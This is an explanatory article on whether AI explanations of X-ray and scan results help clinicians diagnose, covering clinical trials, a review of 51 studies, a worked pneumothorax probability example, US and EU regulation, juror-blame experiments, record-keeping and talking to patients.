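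When the AI was right, its annotated answers multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading unaided. A reader who gets 80% of scans right alone would then get 88% right. The article credits the annotations, but the AI's answer alone could have produced the whole gain. Yesil directly compares annotated and bare answers only on how useful readers found them, and the annotated ones scored slightly higher. The annotations didn't save a significant amount of time.

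Yesil also reports that underreliance lowered performance more than overreliance did. That finding is the title of a paper that appears to describe the same trial, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. The difference may come partly from the mix of right and wrong AI answers. For example, a reader who sees 50 answers, 40 of them right, makes six mistakes if she rejects 15% of the right ones and five if she follows half of the wrong ones. Underreliance then causes more mistakes in total, although she is over three times as likely to follow a wrong answer as to reject a right one.

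A hospital needs the total to choose between two displays for all its patients, but a doctor looking at a doubtful flag for one patient needs to know how often doctors like her accept a false flag.

### Step-by-step reasons

In a trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group saw an answer without an explanation.

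In a late-2025 trial, a control group worked without AI, and three other groups received advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model by then. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in a single diagnosis.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
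|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. For the list, the last column counts only GPT-4's first choice.)

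Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures give two reasons to doubt this.

First, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses, from 15 of the 20 cases right to 16. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. If none of them would have solved the extra case with wrong advice, better advice alone would add about 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2 points.

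Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did better than the group with bare answers. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been right in every form or wrong in every form, the reasoning made no significant difference. In those cases the groups differed only in the explanation, but the restriction leaves less data, and Spitzer and colleagues object that it excludes the cases in which AI support mattered most. It therefore remains unsettled whether the reasoning itself helped.

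The other reason, shown in the last column of the table, is that radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether or not they could read the reasoning. They also followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when GPT-4's reasoning was faulty and 91% of the time when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty ones should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis. These percentages come from few cases, only four of which had a wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group, so they can't rule out a modest benefit, but they don't support the idea that radiologists were catching errors.

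A simpler possibility is that the reasoning made GPT-4's correct answers more persuasive. GPT-4 alone scored higher than any group of radiologists, so anything that made the radiologists defer to it more would have raised their average score.

The list of five diagnoses did badly, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong in seven cases in this group, compared with four or five in the others, and the additional cases may have been hard.

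### True statements that support a wrong diagnosis

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when an explanation and a diagnosis differ in quality. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. One set came with only the AI's answer, and the other three added a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every set, although participants were told they were using four different models.

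Three radiologists had rated the facts in each explanation separately from the diagnosis. One can be correct when the other is wrong. For example, an AI might correctly describe a hazy area low in the right lung but attribute it to bleeding when the patient has pneumonia. A doctor who checks the description and finds it correct may then accept the diagnosis too.

Averaged over all cases, readers were about equally accurate with each of the four displays, but Kayser and colleagues found differences when they separated right from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, readers who had only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When a wrong diagnosis came with a comparatively accurate text, readers were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

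Text and heat map together did best when the quality of the explanation matched the advice, with good explanations for right diagnoses and poor ones for wrong diagnoses. Readers were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. When explanation quality didn't match the advice, they were about four points less accurate than with no explanation, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The gain and the loss largely cancelled out, and readers took longer with the combined display, averaging 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 for the answer alone.

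A bad explanation can be a useful warning, but only if the AI's wrong diagnoses come with bad explanations. A newer vision-language model that describes the image accurately but draws the wrong conclusion would give readers fewer signs of the error. Kayser and colleagues tested a small, purpose-built model that wrote short statements in the style of a radiology report. The same balance may not hold for a page of fluent reasoning.

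### The pattern across 51 studies

A May 2026 systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI results for medical images. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Studies reporting an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
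| Clinicians found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians made better diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians were safer from the AI's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

Results are worse for outcomes closer to protecting the patient from a mistake, and far fewer studies measured those outcomes. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians.

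The 23 studies with better decisions are also less encouraging than they look, because in some of them the improvement attributed to the explanation came from the AI's prediction. In one of the 23, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% after they saw the AI's prediction for each scan, and to 88.5% after they also saw a heat map.

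The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the six points. The heat map added the other 0.8, or about seven readings in 875, and this gain was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons did change some answers after seeing the heat map, and 31% of those changes were wrong. Since the heat map always came last, the small gain might have come from looking again.

In one of the eight studies with a low risk of bias, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when the AI's explanations were more detailed. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's results for breast cancer, adding confidence figures and then maps of the tumour. The clinicians also understood the more detailed versions less well, while their trust in the AI stayed about the same.

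Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence is the trial of counterfactual X-rays by Mertes and colleagues, but nearly all of its participants were laypeople. The retrieval trials with doctors gave mixed results.

The two studies that reported better safety are both by Cabitza and colleagues, and both used displays designed to make readers think. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten readers saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. This approach makes sense because a reader who sees evidence on both sides can't simply agree. But both studies are small, and other researchers have not yet repeated them. By contrast, ten clinicians in a study by Bergomi and colleagues agreed with the AI 86% of the time on cases chosen because it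 was wrong.

### In a working emergency department

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading test cases on a screen. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe an exception from 2020. Carlile and colleagues added an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps to routine work in an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it on chest X-rays from patients who might have COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but according to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

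An emergency physician has examined the patient and may have blood results and a history, so an AI's reading of the X-ray can add less than it does in an experiment built around the image. The same information should also protect her from some wrong advice. Experiments may therefore exaggerate both the help and the harm. This is not a safe assumption, however, because real doctors are also tired and interrupted, and the study had no group that saw the AI's answer without a heat map.

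The review also includes a three-centre study with a different result, in which an AI with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. An ultrasound operator can move the probe and look again while the AI is running, which may make its suggestions easier to check than a flag on a finished X-ray.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

In Wagner and Schlippe's (2026) survey experiment, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of the 33 participants, doctors and a few medical students, agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. They rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. A box drawn on the X-ray combined with a written report was rated highest on every measure, scoring 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable. Heat maps were rated lower than no explanation on most measures.

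The participants also diagnosed two X-rays with each kind of explanation, one where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Even with the highest-rated combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Heat maps, which were rated lowest, also led to the most false diagnoses. But with only two X-rays per format, a hard image could account for a bad result.

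Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. But the written explanations left participants most vulnerable to wrong advice.

Clinicians' ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. When the advice was right, physicians who had boxes from ChestAId were 7.5 points more accurate than those who had comparison images, but they found the advice no more useful and felt no more confident. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study gave similar helpfulness ratings whichever form of advice they had.

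When a doctor rates an explanation, she usually doesn't know whether the diagnosis was right, so even a careful doctor will give a clear, specific text the same mark whether it persuaded her of something true or something false. Doctors may also misjudge how well they have understood. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues rate among the eight most reliable, participants often thought they understood the AI's displays better than they did.

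If doctors report high satisfaction with an explanation display, they will probably use it. To show that the display improves diagnoses, a manufacturer needs results from doctors who saw only the AI's diagnosis, and from cases where the AI was wrong.

### When an explanation helps

The best-supported benefit of an explanation is that it can lead a doctor to the right answer. This is most useful when she might otherwise have missed or rejected the finding and the explanation points to something she can check quickly. The boxes in the ChestAId experiment fit this description. For radiologists, the boxes were clearly better than comparison images only when ChestAId displayed low confidence, which is when a radiologist would be most inclined to ignore it.

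There is much less evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong answers, and some displays made overreliance worse. A newer study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that clinicians may be better off without explanations. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Showing explanations before people had formed their own opinion also made them rely on the AI more.

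If doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, its advice influences them less, whether it is right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic suggestions made general practitioners more accurate if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Reading the image first therefore makes most sense when the doctor is good at the task and a false diagnosis would do serious harm, such as when deciding whether to insert a chest drain.

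A sentence about the lung's edge could help a hesitant doctor see the injured patient's pneumothorax. The same sentence would be false for the patient whose lung has expanded again, so it puts that patient at more risk. On the evidence so far, many doctors would accept the false sentence unless they had already read the X-ray themselves.

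## Reaching, recording and explaining the decision

A doctor who reads the injured patient's X-ray before opening the AI's result has two opinions to compare. If she opens the result first, she can no longer tell whether she would have seen the lung's edge without it. She can keep the two opinions apart by working in this order:

1. Estimate the prior from the patient's history and examination, then read the image and note an opinion.
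2. Look at the AI's result.
3. Work out what the result means for this patient.
4. Check on the image each finding that the AI marks or describes.
5. Decide, order another test or ask a colleague.

The note can be as short as "possible lung edge, top left". The clinician works out the chance of disease before looking at the heat map or the written rationale because either can be persuasive even when the AI is wrong, and a bright red patch makes it easy to forget that the chance is only 17%. The clinician checks the findings before deciding because a colleague can look at a finding and disagree about it, which isn't possible with a score.

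Triage software alerts the doctor before she has opened the X-ray, so she can't follow this order exactly. She can still leave any other AI output closed until she has read the image. In an emergency she may have to skip all five steps. If a patient with a suspected pneumothorax is struggling to breathe and their blood pressure is collapsing, doctors release the trapped air from the chest without waiting for an X-ray or the AI.

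### Does reading first help?

There is only weak evidence that physicians diagnose more accurately when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two recent experiments, neither of which used medical images. In one, by Everett and colleagues, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other, by Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

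There is better evidence that doctors can't rely on an explanation to reveal a mistake afterwards. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The clinicians regained little of that accuracy when they were shown which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

Everett and colleagues also found a reason for doctors to withhold their opinion until the AI has answered. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. If a doctor types in her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion, the AI may repeat her own diagnosis. This can happen with a vision-language model, which takes text as well as images, but not with a diagnostic model that receives only the X-ray.

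The main argument for reading the image before consulting the AI is therefore that the doctor can weigh her own reading as evidence and tell when the AI has changed her mind. A hospital that records these changes can count how often they were right. The main risk is that an inexperienced reader will commit to a wrong idea and then give too little weight to good advice from the AI. Brode, whose review Bihorac cites, nevertheless recommends that doctors form an assessment before consulting AI, and wants developers to build that step into the software.

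### Working through the injured patient's case

The doctor sets the prior at 30% because of the injury and the sudden breathlessness. She reads the X-ray and notes a thin line (the *pleural line*) near the top of the left lung, with no lung markings beyond it. Then she opens the AI's result, a flag with a score of 0.83. In the hospital's test, scores between 0.8 and 0.9 had a likelihood ratio of 10, so the score alone would raise the chance of pneumothorax from 30% to 81%.

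The heat map has a red patch in the right place. If the doctor treated it as a second flag and multiplied the odds by 10 again, she would get 98%. But the map rearranges evidence that is already in the score, so she should count it only if it separates sick from healthy patients who have the same score:

likelihood ratio of new evidence = (share of sick patients with this score who show it) / (share of healthy patients with this score who show it)

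In the hospital's test, 30 patients with a pneumothorax and 27 without one scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose the patch lay over the top of a lung in 28 of the 30 and in 25 of the 27. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01, so the chance of pneumothorax stays at 81%.

By contrast, suppose doctors saw a clear pleural line in 24 of the 30 sick patients and in 3 of the 27 healthy ones, mistaking skin folds for the edge of a lung. Seeing the line would then have a likelihood ratio of 7.2, which raises the chance that a patient is sick from 81% to 97%.

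Even this evidence overlaps with the score. Suppose that, among all the patients tested, regardless of score, doctors saw such a line in 80% of those with a pneumothorax and 2% of those without. The line's likelihood ratio would be 40. Multiplying the odds by both 10 and 40 would give a probability of 99.4%, which is too high because some skin folds both look like such a line to doctors and get a high score from the model.

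The calculation can also start with the doctor's own reading. Seeing the line raises the chance from 30% to 94%, and the AI's score then raises it to 97%. So the score adds little if she has already seen a clear line, but it matters much more if she is unsure or has missed the line.

An ultrasound scan adds more because it depends on a different sign. As a patient breathes, a healthy lung visibly slides against the chest wall, and air between the two hides the movement. A fold of skin on the X-ray does not affect this sliding. In the table, ultrasound is assumed to detect 90% of pneumothoraces and to give a false alarm in 2% of patients without one.

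| What the doctor sees on the X-ray | Chance before ultrasound | If ultrasound suggests air | If ultrasound looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear pleural line | 97% | Over 99% | 76% |
| No pleural line | 49% | 98% | 9% |

Few hospitals have counts this detailed, and a doctor without them shouldn't invent precise percentages. She can still apply the reasoning by asking whether each new piece of evidence could be wrong for the same reason as the last one.

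Even when the chance of a pneumothorax is 97%, the doctor still has to consider how large it is and how ill the patient is before choosing a treatment. Doctors often just observe a small pneumothorax in a patient who is breathing comfortably.

The same patient has another X-ray after treatment, when the lung has expanded but the drain is still in place, and the model scores it 0.97. If the model gives nearly every X-ray with a drain a score this high, whether or not any air is left, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the flag is not evidence of a pneumothorax. The doctor follows the lung markings out to the chest wall, finds no pleural line and records that she disagrees with the flag.

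### When the doctor and the AI disagree

If the AI flags a pneumothorax with a score of 0.83 and the doctor sees no pleural line, the next step depends on the patient. The injured patient still has a 49% chance of a pneumothorax, which is too high to dismiss, so they need an ultrasound or CT scan. An average emergency patient, with a prior of 2%, has about a 4% chance and may need only a careful second look, unless something else about them suggests a pneumothorax.

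In that second look, the doctor should first check that the result belongs to this patient and this X-ray. She can then reread the area the AI marked and the rest of the image, and compare the image with earlier X-rays. A colleague's opinion is worth most if he reads the X-ray before hearing what she or the AI concluded. If she asks, "The AI has flagged the left side, can you see anything?", she influences his answer.

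The opposite disagreement arises when the doctor sees a pleural line but the AI doesn't flag the X-ray. The missing flag alone would lower the injured patient's chance of pneumothorax from 30% to 4.5%. But the AI misses 10 of every 100 pneumothoraces. If doctors see a clear line in 6 of those 10 patients, and in only 8 of the 810 healthy patients whom the AI leaves unflagged, the line raises the chance from 4.5% to 74%. A doctor who dropped her finding because the AI didn't flag the X-ray would then usually be wrong.

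A negative AI result is even weaker evidence against a pneumothorax if the air is likely to be shallow or the patient was lying down, since products have missed many more in such cases. It is no evidence about a disease that the product doesn't look for.

A general rule of siding with the AI, or with the doctor, would ignore these differences. A hospital choosing a product can find out how it handles them. Bihorac would ask for a demonstration in which a physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and would then look at what happens when they disagree.

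Some warning signs justify a second test even when the doctor and the AI agree:

- The doctor can't find a sign that the AI marked or described, and has no other good evidence for the diagnosis.
- A drain, another device or a fold of skin lies near the suspected abnormality.
- The patient, the position or the scanner differs from those in the product's tests.
- The score is close to the threshold.
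- The result doesn't fit the patient, such as a large pneumothorax in someone who feels well, or a clear X-ray in someone who is getting more breathless.
- The planned treatment could do serious harm and depends on something only the AI has detected.

The second test shouldn't be able to fail in the same way as the first. Running another AI on the same X-ray is a poor choice because that AI may have learned the same shortcut from similar images.

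### What the law requires

American law has a rule about software whose reasoning a clinician can check, but it doesn't cover AI that reads images. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

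1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A diagnostic model that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so its maker can't escape regulation by meeting the fourth, which looks like a legal demand for explanations. Even with a good heat map or written rationale, the model remains a device, and the rules for its class require testing and labelling.

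The FDA gives the example of software that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary with a single recommended diagnosis. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under the agency's oversight. Medical images include X-rays, CT scans, tissue slides, skin photographs and any ordinary photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), online AI services that interpret medical images directly for consumers generally fall under FDA oversight too.

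The EU AI Act, the main new law in Europe, entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, makers must design these systems so that hospitals can interpret the output and use it properly. The makers' instructions must cover the system's performance and limits, human oversight and the logging of its activity.

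These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but that right does not cover medical devices. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires that people subject to some kinds of automated decision-making receive meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences, though not the model's full workings. These rules mainly concern decisions that software makes alone, so they would usually not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes after reading the X-ray herself.

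A European patient therefore has no general legal right to learn why a model gave their X-ray a particular score. A doctor may still have to explain the diagnosis and treatment, as she would if no AI were involved.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

Medical device laws don't settle who is to blame for a wrong diagnosis. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that liability has traditionally fallen on clinicians, and that opaque models make it harder to establish what caused an error.

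Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors might assign blame in a 2025 experiment with 1,334 American adults. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. One group read about a radiologist who worked without AI. The other four read about one who used it, and the versions differed in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. The table shows how often they sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed, using figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. (AZmed sells radiology AI.)

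| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The pattern was similar for the cancer. When the AI had found it, 78.7% sided against the radiologist, compared with 63.5% when the AI had missed it too.

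Learning the AI's error rate removed the extra blame, which makes sense because a radiologist who disagrees with a flag is easier to defend if half of all flags are wrong. But the error rate has to apply to patients like the one in the case. The invented model's flags are false alarms 84% of the time in average emergency patients, but only 21% of the time in those with an injury and sudden breathlessness. A lawyer who quoted 84% in a case about the injured patient would make ignoring the flag look far more reasonable than it was.

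A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a similar case and varied how the radiologist had worked. Participants were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had read the scan once without AI and again with it. In an interview with the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggested that this double reading might also protect clinical judgement. But AJMC also reported that nobody knows whether it reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

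Both experiments asked people about invented cases, whereas real jurors hear from experts and deliberate together. The cases also concerned missed diseases, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and injured a healthy patient. If doctors fear blame only for ignoring flags, they may order too many scans.

Studies of treatment advice have similar findings. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the American evidence shows that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI advice. Their own experiment examines legal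 systems where court-appointed experts decide instead of jurors.

### What to write in the record

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the stored images. If a doctor overrules a flag without writing down why, a later reader will see the flag but not her reasons, and she may no longer remember them. The record should therefore include her own reading, the AI's result and software version, what she checked, and what she decided.

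The wording matters because a sentence about the patient needs different evidence from a sentence about the model.

| Sentence in the record | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The software flagged a left pneumothorax, and I confirmed it on the image." | Yes, if she found the pleural line herself |
| "I saw a pleural line at the top of the left lung before I opened the AI result." | Yes, if she noted it at the time |
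| "The software flagged this because of the pleural line." | No. She knows that the line is there, but not that it raised the score |
| "The heat map confirms the pneumothorax." | No. The map shows where the evidence for the score came from, not whether the patient has the disease |
| "The AI is 83% certain." | No, unless someone has shown that its scores match real frequencies in similar patients |
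| "The software did not flag the X-ray, so there is no pneumothorax." | No. The missing flag lowers the chance but doesn't rule the disease out |
| "The software flagged a left pneumothorax. I saw no pleural line, and an ultrasound scan was normal." | Yes. It records the disagreement and the test that followed |

To support the claim that the model relied on the pleural line, an engineer would have to erase the line from the image and run the model again, and few doctors will have such a test for their patient. They can leave the claim out without weakening the case for a pneumothorax, because the line is evidence of one whether or not the model used it.

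If the doctor changes her mind after seeing the AI's result, she should write that down too. For example, she could write, "I first read this X-ray as normal. After the AI flagged it, I looked again and saw a pleural line." This honestly describes a good use of AI. A record that gave only the final diagnosis would make her reading look more independent than it was.

### What to tell the patient

Patients need less detail but the same honesty. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling them in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and keeping the software's estimate separate from the clinician's recommendation. For the injured patient, the doctor might say:

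"There is air around your left lung. I can see the edge of the lung on the X-ray, where it has come away from the chest wall, and the ultrasound fits with that. A computer program flagged the same problem. I recommend a tube to let the air out, and I'll explain the risks and the alternatives."

If she had seen no line and had not yet done the ultrasound, she might say, "A computer program flagged possible air around your lung. I can't see it on the X-ray, but about half of patients in your situation would have it, so I'd like to do an ultrasound scan before we decide on treatment."

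A doctor who reads the X-ray before seeing the AI's output can tell the patient so, which may matter to the patient. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked members of the public in Germany to imagine eye consultations in which the doctor used AI. In the first of two experiments, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features or added information. In the second, with 570 people, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. The type of AI support did not significantly affect how willing people were to follow the advice, so the effect on real patients' choices may be small.

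Patients may also want counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the result to change. A November news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

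A doctor can give both a causal and a counterfactual explanation without guessing about the model, by talking about the patient's chest. "The broken rib probably punctured your lung, and air leaked out" gives a cause. "If your lung were fully expanded, we would see its markings all the way out to the ribs" is a counterfactual she can illustrate on the X-ray. But "the program wouldn't have flagged you without that line" is a claim about the software, and she would need an engineer's test to support it.

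She should be just as careful about repeating the AI's own reasons. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people in which an AI explained its judgements of skin problems in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, but the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training. Patients have even more reason to believe an unchecked explanation when they hear it from a doctor.

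If the patient asks why the program flagged the X-ray, the doctor can answer: "I don't know exactly what it responded to, but I know how often it's right for patients like you, and I've checked your X-ray myself."
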